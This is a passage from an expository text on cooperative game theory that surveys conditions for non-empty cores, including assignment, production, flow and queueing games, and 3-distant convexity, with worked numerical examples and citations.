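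Sharing time does not help because the market has two sides. If buyers and sellers who share their time form a closed loop, buyers and sellers alternate around it, so it has an even number of members. Every second link in the loop gives one set of whole pairs, and the remaining links give another. A half-time schedule over the loop earns the average of what the two sets earn, so at least one set earns as much as the schedule. Vazirani (2023) explains the general case in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games*: the constraints of this linear program have a property called total unimodularity, which ensures that an optimal solution in whole numbers exists.

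Vazirani compares assignment games to a tennis club that enters mixed doubles teams in a tournament. If any two players may form a team, loops of an odd number of players are possible and the core can be empty, as in the treasure expedition. Vazirani cites Deng and colleagues' result that the core of such a game is non-empty exactly when letting players split their time between partners cannot raise the total value.

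Exactness of an assignment game depends directly on the gains. Let there be equally many buyers and sellers, adding traders with zero gains if necessary, and number them so that the best assignment pairs buyer i with seller i. Hoffmann and Sudhölter cite Solymosi and Raghavan's result that the game is exact if and only if

- aᵢᵢ ≥ aᵢⱼ and aᵢᵢ ≥ aⱼᵢ for all i and j, so that no trader could gain more in total with another partner;
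- aᵢᵢ + aⱼₖ ≥ aᵢₖ + aⱼᵢ for all i, j and k.

Hoffmann and Sudhölter prove that the Shapley value is in the core of every exact assignment game. According to van den Brink and colleagues, it can also be in the core of an assignment game that is not exact. They prove that the Banzhaf value, which averages each player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players with equal weights, is in the core of an assignment game if and only if the game is exact.

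### Production, networks and inventories

In a linear production game, each player i owns a bundle bᵢ of resources, and a coalition pools its resources to make the products that earn the most at given market prices. Let y be the optimal dual prices in the grand coalition's linear program, and let each player's payment be the value of their bundle at these prices. By strong duality, the payments add up to v(N). The dual constraints require only that the resources in each product cost at least what the product sells for. Since this does not depend on who owns the resources, y also satisfies the constraints for every coalition S. The bundle of S is therefore worth at least v(S) at these prices, so the payments are in the core.

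The glove game is a linear production game in which gloves are the resources and a pair is the product. With one left glove and two right gloves, the dual price of a left glove is 1 and that of a right glove is 0, which gives the core allocation (0, 0, 1). Dual prices also give a core allocation in every subgame, so linear production games are totally balanced.

This requires divisible items. If the players can make only whole items, the result can be the majority game, as with the players who pool their budgets to buy a single item.

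In a flow game, each player owns links in a network, and a coalition's worth is the largest flow it can send from the source to the destination through its own links. A minimum cut is a set of links that every route must cross, with the smallest possible total capacity. Paying each player the capacity of his links in a minimum cut gives a core allocation. The payments add up to the largest possible flow by the max-flow min-cut theorem, a case of linear programming duality. A coalition's flow must cross the cut through its own links, so its worth cannot exceed what it receives. Vazirani notes that this allocation may give everything to a single player.

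Kroupa and Studený report that flow games, like market games, are exactly the totally balanced games. Every market game can therefore also be represented as a flow game on a network, and duality guarantees that its core is non-empty.

On the cost side, Guardiola, Meca and Puerto (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo allocations in Production-Inventory games*, study firms that must meet demand over several periods. Firms that cooperate produce, store goods and postpone deliveries at the lowest cost available to any member. In one of their examples, three firms have the following demands and unit production costs:

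| Firm | Demand in periods 1, 2, 3 | Unit cost in periods 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 5 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 8, 12, 6 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 6, 5, 2 | 3, 1, 1 |

Storing goods or postponing deliveries saves nothing in this example. The firms' costs are 35, 34 and 25 alone, 51 for firms 1 and 2, 38 for firms 1 and 3, 53 for firms 2 and 3, and 64 for all three. (Guardiola and colleagues list 36 for firm 2, but its demands and unit costs give 16 + 12 + 6 = 34.)

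The game is not concave, because firm 2 adds 16 to firm 1's cost but 26 to the cost of firms 1 and 3. Firm 2's own demand costs 26 in both cases. When it joins firm 1 alone, it also cuts the cost of each of firm 1's ten units in period 2 from 2 to 1, which saves 10. With firm 3 in the coalition, firm 1 already has this saving.

At the grand coalition's dual prices, which are 1 in every period, the firms pay 25, 26 and 13. A coalition's own dual prices are never lower than these, so its members never pay more in total than the coalition's own cost. This allocation, called the Owen point, is therefore in the anti-core. Guardiola and colleagues object that it gives firm 1 no reward for its cheap production in period 1, although firms 2 and 3 would together pay 53 instead of 39 without that production. They propose other anti-core allocations that compensate such firms.

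Duality also works for some nonlinear problems. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats games in which coalitions choose among activities whose combined value is not a simple sum. When a combination is never worth more than the sum of its activities' separate values, the paper gives an exact condition for a non-empty core and a dual program whose optimal solutions correspond one for one to core allocations. Previously, such complete results for broad classes existed only for linear problems.

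### How hard the tests are

Four worths can be enough to show that a game is not convex, and one balanced collection can be enough to show that its core is empty. But proving that a game is convex, or that its core is non-empty, can require every worth if nothing else is known about the game. For example, if each coalition is worth its number of members, the game is additive, so it is convex and has a non-empty core. If the worth of one coalition T, other than the empty coalition and N, is raised by 1, then T and N∖T are worth n + 1 together while N is worth n, so the game is not convex and its core is empty. A test must read v(T) to distinguish the two games. Since T can be any of 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions, the test must read all their worths, more than a billion for 30 players. Lowering v(T) by 1 instead shows the same for concavity and the anti-core.

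A game's structure can remove this difficulty. In an assignment game with 100 buyers and 100 sellers, there are about 10⁶⁰ coalitions, but the dual linear program has only 200 payoffs as variables and 10,000 constraints, one for each buyer–seller pair. Solving it gives a core allocation, and any other allocation can be checked by verifying its total and the same constraints. Vazirani contrasts this with the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, whose linear program has a variable for every coalition and so does not by itself give an efficient method.

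Even when a core allocation is easy to find, it can be hard to check whether another allocation is in the core. Guardiola and colleagues list minimum cost spanning tree, flow, linear production and facility location games among those for which this check is NP-hard. They show that it is also NP-hard for production-inventory games, although a short formula gives the Owen point. They also show that the number of corners of the anti-cores of these games can grow exponentially with the number of firms. Efficient checks exist for routing games and several games based on graphs, including matching games.

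In a convex game, an efficient algorithm can check whether an allocation x is in the core, as long as the worth v(S) of any coalition S is easy to calculate. It does this by minimising the surplus x(S) − v(S), which is a submodular function of S. In a linear production game, the surplus need not be submodular, and duality guarantees only that one particular allocation is in the core.

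## Weaker conditions than convexity

Convexity puts every marginal vector in the core, which is more than a non-empty core requires. Several weaker conditions still guarantee a non-empty core, though some or all marginal vectors may lie outside it. Others allow an empty core but make it easy to check whether it is empty.

### One order that works

A game is permutationally convex if there is an order of the players in which a group adds at least as much when more of the players at the front are already there. Number the players in this order and write [k] for the first k of them, with [0] the empty coalition. The condition is

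v([j] ∪ S) − v([j]) ≤ v([k] ∪ S) − v([k])

whenever j ≤ k and S contains none of the first k players. Granot and Huberman introduced it in 1982 for minimum cost spanning tree games, in which customers share the cost of the cheapest network that links them to a supplier.

The marginal vector of this order is in the core. Let i be the first member of any coalition S in the order. By the condition, S adds at least as much to the players before i as to the empty coalition, where it adds v(S). What S adds to the players before i is i's marginal contribution plus what the other members of S add to [i]. By the condition again, those members add at least as much to the players before the next member of S as to [i], and the argument repeats until the last member. The members' payoffs therefore add up to at least v(S).

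In the glove game where players 1 and 2 each own a right glove and player 3 owns the only left glove, the order 1, 2, 3 satisfies the condition. Player 3 adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to player 1, and 1 to players 1 and 2 together. Players 2 and 3 together add 1 to the empty coalition and 1 to player 1. The order 3, 1, 2 fails the condition because player 2 adds 1 to player 3 but 0 to players 1 and 3 together. This is one of the two orders whose marginal vectors are outside the core.

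### Average convexity and the Shapley value

The firm's game, in which profit is 6 with one worker and 10 with two, is not convex, because the second worker adds less than the first. When worker B joins the firm and worker A, A's contribution falls from 6 to 4, but the firm's rises from 6 to 10, so the sum of their contributions rises from 12 to 14.

Average convexity, which Iñarra and Usategui introduced in 1993, requires only that these totals do not fall:

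Σ_{i∈S} [v(S) − v(S∖{i})] ≤ Σ_{i∈S} [v(T) − v(T∖{i})]

for all coalitions S ⊆ T. The firm's game satisfies it. Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games*, cite it as a sufficient condition for the Shapley value to be in the core.

The proof conditions on which player enters last. In the subgame on T, each member of T is equally likely to be last. The last player receives his marginal contribution to the others, and they receive their Shapley values in the subgame without him. Suppose that the Shapley value of every smaller subgame is in that subgame's core, and let S be a coalition inside T.

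- If the last player j is outside S, the members of S receive at least v(S).
- If j belongs to S, the other members receive at least v(S∖{j}), and j receives v(T) − v(T∖{j}). Summed over all members j of S, average convexity makes these amounts at least as large as the sum of v(S∖{j}) + [v(S) − v(S∖{j})], which is v(S) once for each member.

On average over all last players, S therefore receives at least v(S).

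The Shapley value of the firm's game gives the firm 16/3 and each worker 7/3, which is below the workers' limit of 4. If the profit with one worker is p instead of 6, the game is average convex for p up to 20/3, while the Shapley value stays in the core for p up to 8. Average convexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to be in the core. In games where a coalition's worth depends only on its size, average convexity is equivalent to convexity, because all members of a coalition make the same contribution.

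Abe and Nakada also describe all games whose Shapley value is in the core. These games form a cone generated by the additive games and one other game for each minimal balanced collection except {N}.

### Limits on what each player can receive

No core allocation pays player i more than his contribution to everyone else, bᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}), so bᵢ is his ceiling. If every player outside S receives his ceiling, the members of S are left with

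v(N) − b(N∖S),

and they receive at least this much in any core allocation, whatever v(S) is. Replace the worth of every coalition with k or more members by this amount. Driessen's k-convexity requires that the replacement lower no worth and that the resulting game be convex. The new game has the same core as the old one, because core allocations already satisfied the raised requirements. A k-convex game therefore has a non-empty core. For k = n, only N is affected and its worth does not change, so n-convexity is convexity itself.

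The other extreme, k = 1, is the furthest from convexity. A game is 1-convex if v(S) ≤ v(N) − b(N∖S) for every non-empty coalition S and the ceilings add up to at least v(N). Its core then consists of all divisions of v(N) in which nobody receives more than their ceiling. Dehez (2021), in *1-convex transferable utility games, a reappraisal*, gives an example in which single players are worth 0, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 21, 25 and 28, and all three players together are worth 41. The ceilings are 13, 16 and 20, which add up to 8 more than v(N). The core is the triangle with corners (5, 16, 20), (13, 8, 20) and (13, 16, 12), each found by subtracting the whole 8 from one player's ceiling. No marginal vector is in the core, because the first player to enter receives 0 and every player receives a positive amount in the core. The nucleolus is the centre of the triangle, about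 (10.3, 13.3, 17.3).

The core of a 1-convex game either has this form, with one corner for each player, or is a single point. The game need not be superadditive. Dehez mentions a four-player game in which each coalition is worth its number of members, except that {1,2} is worth only 1. Its core contains only (1, 1, 1, 1). The Shapley value can lie outside the core, as in the glove game, where the ceilings are 0, 0 and 1.

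### Paying players off one at a time

Bahel (2019), in *Hyperadditive Games and Applications to Networks or Matching Problems*, starts from a superadditive game with non-negative worths and pays player i his ceiling bᵢ. The remaining players may still use i at that price, so a coalition S of them is now worth the larger of v(S) and v(S ∪ {i}) − bᵢ. Bahel calls the resulting game the marginal game of i. Further players can then be paid off one by one in the same way. The original game is hyperadditive if every game that can arise, in whatever order players leave, is superadditive.

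To see that the core is non-empty, suppose y is a core allocation of the marginal game of i, and extend it by paying i the amount bᵢ. A coalition S without i receives at least v(S). When i joins S, the coalition receives at least (v(S ∪ {i}) − bᵢ) + bᵢ = v(S ∪ {i}). Player i alone receives bᵢ, which is at least v({i}) because the game is superadditive. The extended allocation is therefore in the core of the game with i. Starting from the last remaining player and adding the others back, we reach a core allocation of the whole game.

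In the running example with a = 0.6, player 1 leaves with 0.4. Players 2 and 3 are then worth 0.6 together and 0.2 each alone, because either can earn 0.6 with player 1 and pay him 0.4. Player 2 leaves with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and player 3 keeps 0.2. The vector (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is a corner of the core, although no marginal vector of the game is in the core.

Bahel's example has four players whose coalitions of one, two, three and four members are worth 0, 6, 14 and 20. The fourth player adds less than the third, so the game is not convex. In the order they leave, the players receive 6, 6, 6 and 2.

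The average of the payments over all orders, which Bahel calls the average marginal value, is in the core of every hyperadditive game. In a convex game, i adds at most bᵢ to any coalition, so no coalition gains by using him at that price, and the marginal game is the subgame without him. The payments for each order are then the ordinary marginal vector for the reverse order, so their average is the Shapley value. In the glove game, the average marginal value is (0, 0, 1), which is in the core, but the Shapley value is not.

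In hyperadditive games, as in convex games, the bargaining set equals the core. Hyperadditive games include veto games, in which some player belongs to every coalition with positive worth and worth never falls as a coalition grows. The majority game with five players is superadditive but not hyperadditive, because after one player leaves with 0, any two of the remaining four are worth 1 and all four together are also worth only 1.

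### Conditions that allow an empty core

Semi-convexity, which Driessen and Tijs introduced in 1985, requires a game to be superadditive and to satisfy

v(S) − b(S∖{i}) ≤ v({i})

for every coalition S and every member i. No player can then do better than alone by forming a coalition and paying its other members their ceilings. The four-player game with worths 0, 2, 3 and 6 by size is semi-convex but not convex. Every ceiling is 3, so a player who forms a pair would lose 1, and one who forms a larger group would lose 3.

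According to Bando and colleagues, semi-convexity guarantees a non-empty core for up to four players, but it does not for five. Suppose coalitions of one or two players are worth 0, coalitions of three or four are worth 2, and all five players together are worth 3. Each player adds 1 to the coalition of all five, so his ceiling is 1. A player who forms a coalition and gives the other members their ceilings keeps at most 0, which is what he earns alone, so the game is semi-convex. It is also superadditive. Its core is empty because each of the ten coalitions of three must receive at least 2, which makes 20 in total. Each player belongs to six of these coalitions, so their payoffs add up to only 6 × 3 = 18.

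Almost convexity, due to Núñez and Rafels, drops the convexity inequality for pairs of coalitions with S ∪ T = N. Equivalently, every proper subgame is convex. The running example is almost convex for every a ≥ 0, but its core may be empty. *On extreme points of the core and reduced games* (1998) proves that when an almost convex game has a non-empty core, the core's corners are the payments that players receive if they leave one at a time as in Bahel's procedure.

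While almost convexity exempts coalitions that together cover all the players, 3-distant convexity exempts coalitions that are nearly the same. A game is 3-distant convex if

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T)

whenever at least three players belong to exactly one of S and T. If S and T are not nested, the inequality can therefore fail only when T is S with one member swapped for an outsider. Mizutani (2024), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Minimizing k-Distant Submodular Functions*, introduced the idea in optimisation, with any number k in place of 3, and showed that it has a form in marginal contributions. For k = 3, a player's contribution must not fall when at least two others join the coalition, but it may fall when only one does.

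The inequalities in the two-player form of convexity compare only coalitions that differ by swapping one player, and 3-distant convexity doesn't require any of them. The other convexity inequalities then no longer follow from these and become separate requirements.

The running example satisfies the various conditions for the following values of a. Its core is non-empty for a ≤ 2/3.

| Condition | Guarantees a non-empty core | Values of a |
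|---|---|---|
| Convex | yes | 0 to 1/2 |
| Permutationally convex | yes | 0 to 1/2 |
| Average convex | yes | 0 to 1/2 |
| 1-convex | yes | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Hyperadditive | yes | 0 to 2/3 |
| Semi-convex | up to four players | 0 to 1/2 |
| Almost convex | no | 0 or more |
| 3-distant convex | no | 1 or less |

### A single inequality for 3-distant convex games

Bando and colleagues proved that a 3-distant convex game has a non-empty core exactly when

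v(N) ≥ (1/(n − 1)) Σ v(N∖{i}),

where the sum runs over all players. They assume throughout that v(N) is at least the sum of the single worths, without which the core is empty anyway. The inequality is the balancedness condition for one collection, the n coalitions that leave out one player, each with weight 1/(n − 1). It also says that the players' ceilings add up to at least v(N).

This is a balancedness condition, so any game with a non-empty core satisfies it. For the converse, we choose a timetable as in the uncrossing proof for convex games. Among the timetables with the highest total worth, we take one with the largest weighted sum of squared coalition sizes. In a 3-distant convex game, we may uncross two coalitions only if they differ by at least three players. Any two coalitions in the chosen timetable are therefore nested or differ by one swap.

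The timetable includes no coalition X with at least two members and at least two outsiders. If it did, every other coalition S in it would contain X, lie inside X, or be X with one member swapped for an outsider. Each such S contains at least as large a share of X's members as of the outsiders. This holds for a swap because S keeps at least half of X's members and takes in at most half of the outsiders. The members of X would then spend, on average, at least as much time in these other coalitions as the outsiders do. This is impossible, because the outsiders spend all their time there and the members of X spend some of theirs in X.

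This leaves N, the coalitions that lack one player, and single players. With at least three players, the single players also drop out:

- Suppose player i works alone for longer than player j, and nobody works alone for longer than i. Then j must spend time in a coalition without i, and this can only be N∖{i}. Merging {i} with N∖{i} does not lower the total worth, because they differ by all n players, and it raises the sum of squares. This contradicts the choice of timetable.
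- If all players work alone for the same time, they can spend it together instead. This does not lower the total worth either, because v(N) is at least the sum of the single worths, and it also raises the sum of squares.

Only N and the coalitions that lack one player remain. Each player is absent from exactly one of these smaller coalitions, so the smaller coalitions must all have the same weight. The best timetable is therefore worth a weighted average of v(N) and (1/(n − 1)) Σ v(N∖{i}). If the inequality holds, the second term is at most v(N), so the average is too, and the game is balanced.

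In the running example, the inequality is 1 ≥ 3a/2, which again gives a ≤ 2/3. Any two of the three pairs differ by swapping one player, so restricted uncrossing cannot be applied to them.

For a game whose worths depend only on coalition size, 3-distant convexity requires each player's marginal contribution to be at least as large as any made two or more places earlier. In the four-player exact game, the contributions are 0, 2, 1 and 3, so it is 3-distant convex. Replacing two overlapping pairs with their union and intersection would lower the total worth, but the proof doesn't use this step. The inequality holds because the grand coalition's worth, 6, is more than the weighted total for the four three-player coalitions, 4 · 3/3 = 4.

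The treasure expedition, in which successive members add 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, is 3-distant convex if it has three or four members, and the inequality correctly gives an empty core for three and a non-empty core for four. With five members the game is not 3-distant convex, because the fifth member adds 0 while the second adds 1.

### Finding a core allocation

The proof by uncrossing does not produce an allocation, and the marginal vectors may all lie outside the core. Bando and colleagues therefore let the players enter in a fixed order and correct the payoffs along the way. They first subtract an additive game so that each single player is worth 0. When a player enters, let M be the set of players already present and L be M together with the new player. If L fails the inequality, the game restricted to L has an empty core, and the algorithm records this and moves on. Otherwise there are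 three cases.

1. If v(M) is not negative and M has a core allocation, the newcomer receives v(L) − v(M) and the others keep their payoffs. If someone now receives more than his ceiling in L, the algorithm cuts his payoff to the ceiling and gives the excess to players who are below theirs. The inequality ensures that they have enough room.
2. If v(M) is not negative but M's core is empty, M needs some extra amount e to satisfy the inequality. The algorithm pays each member of M his contribution to the rest of M, plus e. The newcomer receives v(L) − v(M) − e.
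3. If v(M) is negative, the newcomer receives v(L) and everyone else 0.

In the exact game with worths 0, 2, 3 and 6, players 1 and 2 start with (0, 2). Player 3 adds 1, making the payoffs (0, 2, 1). Each player's ceiling in this group of three is 1, so player 2 passes 1 to player 1, which gives (1, 1, 1). Player 4 then adds 3, and (1, 1, 1, 3) is in the core.

The core can be empty at an intermediate step, as in a four-player game where coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 0, 3, 3 and 6. The first three players are together worth 3, but the inequality would require 4.5, so the shortfall e is 1.5. Each of them adds nothing to the worth of the other two and receives 1.5. Player 4 receives the remaining 6 − 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

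In a convex game, the algorithm returns a marginal vector. In any 3-distant convex game, the number of worths it reads and the number of calculations it makes grow at most in proportion to n². Mizutani's earlier method also runs in polynomial time, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, a general linear programming technique that is slow in practice. Mizutani's method works for every fixed k, although the bound on its running time grows with n^k. Mizutani also proves that the problem is W[1]-hard, which is evidence that the dependence on k is unavoidable. Bando and colleagues leave open whether a simple test for the core exists when k is 4 or more.

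Mizutani's method can also check a proposed allocation x by finding the coalition S with the smallest surplus x(S) − v(S), as in a convex game. This works because the surplus satisfies the reversed inequality for the same pairs of coalitions.

### Where such violations arise

Suppose that, in an otherwise convex game, any coalition of two or more players must pay a fixed cost c to communicate. If S and T both have at least two members, they pay c twice, and their union and intersection pay it at most twice. A single player and a larger coalition pay c once, before and after merging. Two single players pay nothing separately but pay c after merging, so the convexity inequality can fail only for them, and the game is 3-distant convex.

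With at least three players, its core is non-empty as long as c is no more than the total gain from cooperation, v(N) minus the sum of the single players' worths. Leaving out one player does not avoid the cost, so coalitions of n − 1 players gain no advantage over N. In the running example with a = 0.4 and c = 0.5, each pair is worth −0.1 and all three players together are worth 0.5. Every division of 0.5 without negative payoffs is in the core, but the subgame of any two players has an empty core because they would do better apart. A 3-distant convex game can therefore be balanced without being totally balanced.

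Mergers can have the opposite effect, with an unusually large gain from the first step. In a model of Bando and colleagues, four firms sell similar products at a unit cost of 2, and a coalition's worth is the profit it can secure whatever prices the other firms set. Without cost savings, the game is convex. Suppose that any merger lowers the unit cost of the merged firms to 1. The first firm then adds 0.92, the second 4.70, the third 4.39 and the fourth 5.99. The game is no longer convex, because the third firm adds less than the second. The second firm's arrival lowers the unit cost of two firms, while the third's lowers only its own.

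This game is 3-distant convex but not convex. The same holds for any reduction in unit cost between about 0.80 and 1.68, while smaller reductions leave the game convex. Bando and colleagues use a reduction of 0.5 as an example where convexity fails, but by their own threshold that game is still convex. An equal split is always in the core of this model, but it ignores which firms save the most by merging. The algorithm's allocation takes this into account.

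Their other application is production with two complementary tasks, such as mining iron ore and mining coal for steel. Each worker can do only one task, and output is (x₁x₂)^0.8, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of workers on the two tasks. One worker produces nothing, the second adds 1, the third 0.74, the fourth 1.29 and the fifth 1.16. A worker without a partner on the other task adds less, as in the treasure expedition, but here returns to scale are large enough that a worker adds more once two others have joined. More generally, the game is 3-distant convex if the exponent is close enough to 1 and any two workers bring more labour than any third.

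### Diminishing contributions and the same inequality

In *Multi-Player Allocations in the Presence of Diminishing Marginal Contributions*, Leng, Luo and Liang (2020) reach the same inequality from the opposite assumption. In their games, a player's contribution to a non-empty coalition never rises as the coalition grows and is never less than what he earns alone. Contributions are only "almost" diminishing because a player may add more to a non-empty coalition than he earns alone. The glove game and the running example with *a* between 1/2 and 1 belong to this class.

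The core consists of exactly the divisions x of v(N) that give no player i more than his ceiling bᵢ. Every such division is in the core because bᵢ is also the smallest contribution player i makes to any non-empty coalition. When he joins one, its worth rises by at least bᵢ and its payoff by at most bᵢ, so the surplus x(S) − v(S) never increases as players join S one at a time to form N. The surplus is 0 at N, so it cannot be negative at S. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the ceilings add up to at least v(N), and in that case the game is also 1-convex.

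In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1 and 2 alone. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 4, 5 and 7, and all three players together are worth 9. The ceilings of 2, 4 and 5 add up to 11, which is more than 9, so the core is non-empty. Its corners are (0, 4, 5), (2, 2, 5) and (2, 4, 3). If {2,3} is worth 6 and all three together are worth 7 instead, the ceilings are 1, 2 and 3. These add up to 6, which is less than 7, so the core is empty.

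The nucleolus reduces every ceiling by the same amount, which gives (4/3, 10/3, 13/3) in the example with the non-empty core. The Shapley value is also in the core there, but it can be outside the core in other games. Suppose single players are worth 0, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 4, 6 and 8, and all three players together are worth 9. The Shapley value is then (2, 3, 4), which gives players 2 and 3 a total of 7, less than the 8 they could earn together. The only core allocation is (1, 3, 5).

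In a 3-distant convex game, reducing every player's ceiling by the same amount may not give a core allocation, even if the game is convex. Bando and colleagues take a three-player game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains players 1 and 2 and 0 otherwise. The ceilings are 1, 1 and 0, and reducing each by 1/3 would leave player 3 with −1/3. Both small and large coalitions limit the core of a 3-distant convex game, so it can have many more than n corners.

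Neither class contains the other. The running example with a = 0.4 is convex, but its contributions rise from 0.4 to 0.6, so they do not diminish. Conversely, suppose coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 0, 3, 6 and 8. After the first player, contributions are 3, 3 and 2, so they diminish in the sense of Leng and colleagues. The game is not 3-distant convex, because the fourth player adds less than the second. Each player's ceiling is 2 and the ceilings add up to 8, so the core contains only the equal division.

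Bahel, Trudeau and Wang (2025), in *Preconvex games*, study a broader class that includes the games of Leng and colleagues. In this class, a player's contribution falls as the group he joins grows, until the group reaches a critical size, and then rises. The core may again be empty, but a condition on the contributions at the critical size guarantees a non-empty core.

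## Worths defined by a coalition's best and worst case

The earlier sections took the worths v(S) as given. But if a coalition's earnings depend on what outsiders do, as with the firms whose rivals can flood the market, defining v(S) requires an assumption about the outsiders' behavior. One alternative is a game in partition function form, mentioned in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, which gives S a separate worth for each way the other players can group themselves. With ten players, such a game has 562,595 worths instead of 1,023. Applied work usually assumes a single scenario for each coalition, often its best or worst case.

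The core is the appropriate solution for worst-case worths, which are lower bounds on each coalition's share, and the anti-core is appropriate for best-case worths, which are upper bounds. A core allocation of the best-case game would have to give every coalition at least its best case at once, and there is rarely enough money for that.

### Acting first and acting last

Atay and Trudeau study problems in which a player's earnings depend only on his own action, but the actions open to him depend on what others have done. In a queue, for example, nobody can take a place that someone else already has. They assume that if some players act and the rest respond, all the players together could have chosen the same combination of actions.

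Let F(S) be the most that S can earn if its members act first, and L(S) the most they can earn after the outsiders have chosen what is best for themselves. If the outsiders have several equally good choices, L(S) is based on the one that is worst for S.

A coalition's worth depends on the assumption that outsiders act in their own interest. In one of Atay and Trudeau's examples, three players buy units of a good from a shared facility, where the first unit costs 0, the second 1, the third 2 and so on. Player 1 values his first unit at 6, his second at 3 and further units at 0. Players 2 and 3 together value their units at 12, 12, 8, 6 and 4. If player 1 goes first and buys two units, the others can earn 24, compared with 32 if they go first. An older definition, the alpha game, lets outsiders do whatever hurts S most, even if nobody would do it in practice. Player 1 could then buy twelve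 units for 66, leaving the others with nothing worth buying. By this definition, every coalition smaller than N is worth 0.

In this facility, and in a queue, outsiders can only take options away from S, so acting first is the best case for S and acting last is the worst. A coalition could also send some members ahead and hold others back, but Atay and Trudeau show that it then never earns more than F(S) or less than L(S). Members who wait cannot gain by letting outsiders choose before them. Members who go first can always take the actions they would have taken at the end, which leaves the outsiders' best choice unchanged.

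### Why both sets are non-empty

When outsiders can only take options away, the anti-core of F is non-empty and lies inside the core of L.

For the inclusion, suppose S acts first and the outsiders respond. Together they earn F(S) + L(N∖S), and since all the players could have chosen these actions jointly,

F(S) + L(N∖S) ≤ v(N).

If an allocation x gives S at most F(S), it gives N∖S at least v(N) − F(S), which is at least L(N∖S). So if no coalition receives more than its best case, every coalition receives at least its worst case.

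If the players follow a plan that earns v(N) and each gets exactly what his own action earns, the resulting allocation is in the anti-core of F. A coalition S that acts first could carry out its part of this plan, because no outsider has taken any options away, so F(S) is at least what S earns under the plan.

This argument does not require F to be concave. Suppose a hall is free for two hours. Player A needs both hours and would earn 3, while players B and C need one hour each and would earn 2 each. If a coalition acts first, its worth is:

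| Coalition | {A} | {B} | {C} | {A,B} | {A,C} | {B,C} | {A,B,C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Player B adds nothing to the worth of A alone but adds 1 to the worth of A and C together, so F is not concave. The anti-core of F still contains the allocation (0, 2, 2), in which B and C use the hall and keep what they earn.

Concavity is still useful for choosing an allocation. If F is concave, its Shapley value is in its anti-core and therefore also in the core of L, even if L is not convex.

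### A queue with waiting costs 3, 2 and 1

Three players each need one period on a machine that serves one of them at a time. Waiting costs them 3, 2 and 1 per period, including the period in which the machine serves them. The cheapest order is 1, 2, 3, which costs 3 · 1 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 10. Since these are costs, the worths are negative:

| Coalition | F (served first) | L (served last) | Dual of F |
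|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | −3 | −9 | −6 |
| {2} | −2 | −6 | −5 |
| {3} | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| {1,2} | −7 | −12 | −9 |
| {1,3} | −5 | −9 | −8 |
| {2,3} | −4 | −7 | −7 |
| {1,2,3} | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The game F is concave. When a player joins a coalition that goes first, he adds his own waiting cost for one period. For each member already there, one of the two must also wait an extra period behind the other, and the total cost is lowest when the one with the lower waiting cost does so. Each additional member therefore lowers the newcomer's contribution. Player 1 contributes −3 on his own, −5 when he joins player 2, −4 when he joins player 3 and −6 when he joins both.

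The game L is convex. A player on his own goes last and waits three periods. For each other member of his coalition, either he or that member can move up one period, and it is best to move the one with the higher waiting cost. Player 1's contribution therefore rises from −9 alone to −6 when he joins either of the others and −3 when he joins both.

The two games are not dual, because the dual of F differs from L for four coalitions. For example, if players 2 and 3 go first and player 1 goes last, the total cost is 4 + 9 = 13 instead of 10. But if player 1 goes first, the others follow in the cheapest order, so the dual of F agrees with L for {2,3}. They agree for every coalition only if all players have the same waiting cost.

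The anti-core of F and the core of L are both hexagons, but the anti-core of F has less than a quarter of the area. Player 3's net cost lies between 1 and 3 in the anti-core of F. In the core of L, he can bear a net cost of up to 3, but he can also gain up to 2 because he makes room for players who are in more of a hurry.

The Shapley values of F and L give two known rules for compensating people who wait. Maniquet (2003), in *A characterization of the Shapley value in queueing problems*, studied the rule based on F, and Youngsub Chun proposed the one based on L in 2006. In the cheapest order, the players bear costs of 3, 4 and 3 before compensation:

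| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Net costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal transfer (Shapley value of F) | pays 1.5 | receives 0.5 | receives 1 | 4.5, 3.5, 2 |
| Maximal transfer (Shapley value of L) | pays 3 | receives 0.5 | receives 2.5 | 6, 3.5, 0.5 |

Both rules give divisions in the core of L. But under the maximal transfer rule, player 3 bears only 0.5, less than the 1 he would bear if the machine served him immediately. This division is outside the anti-core of F, so the inclusion is strict.

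Chun and Hokari prove in *On the Coincidence of the Shapley Value and the Nucleolus* that the minimal transfer rule also gives the nucleolus of F. In the example, player 1's net cost is 1.5 above his best case, and the combined net cost of players 2 and 3 is also 1.5 above theirs. Every other coalition and its complement are also above their best cases by equal amounts. For each such pair, the two amounts have the same sum in every division, so reducing one would increase the other.

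### An objection to the upper bounds

Atay and Trudeau also apply their results to rivers, where the anti-core of F has drawn criticism. Suppose 5 units of water enter at the upstream player's land and none further down. The upstream player's benefit from x units is √x, and the downstream player's is 2√x. Total benefit is highest when they use 1 and 4 units, which gives them benefits of 1 and 4. If the upstream player goes first, he can use all the water and earn √5, about 2.24. The anti-core of F therefore never gives him more than 2.24, so he can't gain by letting water through.

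L is 0 for each player because the other could use all the water first, so the core of L contains every division of 5 without negative payoffs. Some of these compensate the upstream player more generously. But L is very pessimistic, since under it the downstream player can claim water before it has left the upstream player's land. A common alternative counts the water that enters a player's land as his own, so the upstream player is worth 2.24 alone. Stefan Ambec and Yves Sprumont showed that exactly one division respects both these lower bounds and the upper bounds of F. Here it gives the upstream player 2.24 and the downstream player 2.76, so the downstream player receives the whole gain from cooperation.

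### Bankruptcy and the condition for duality

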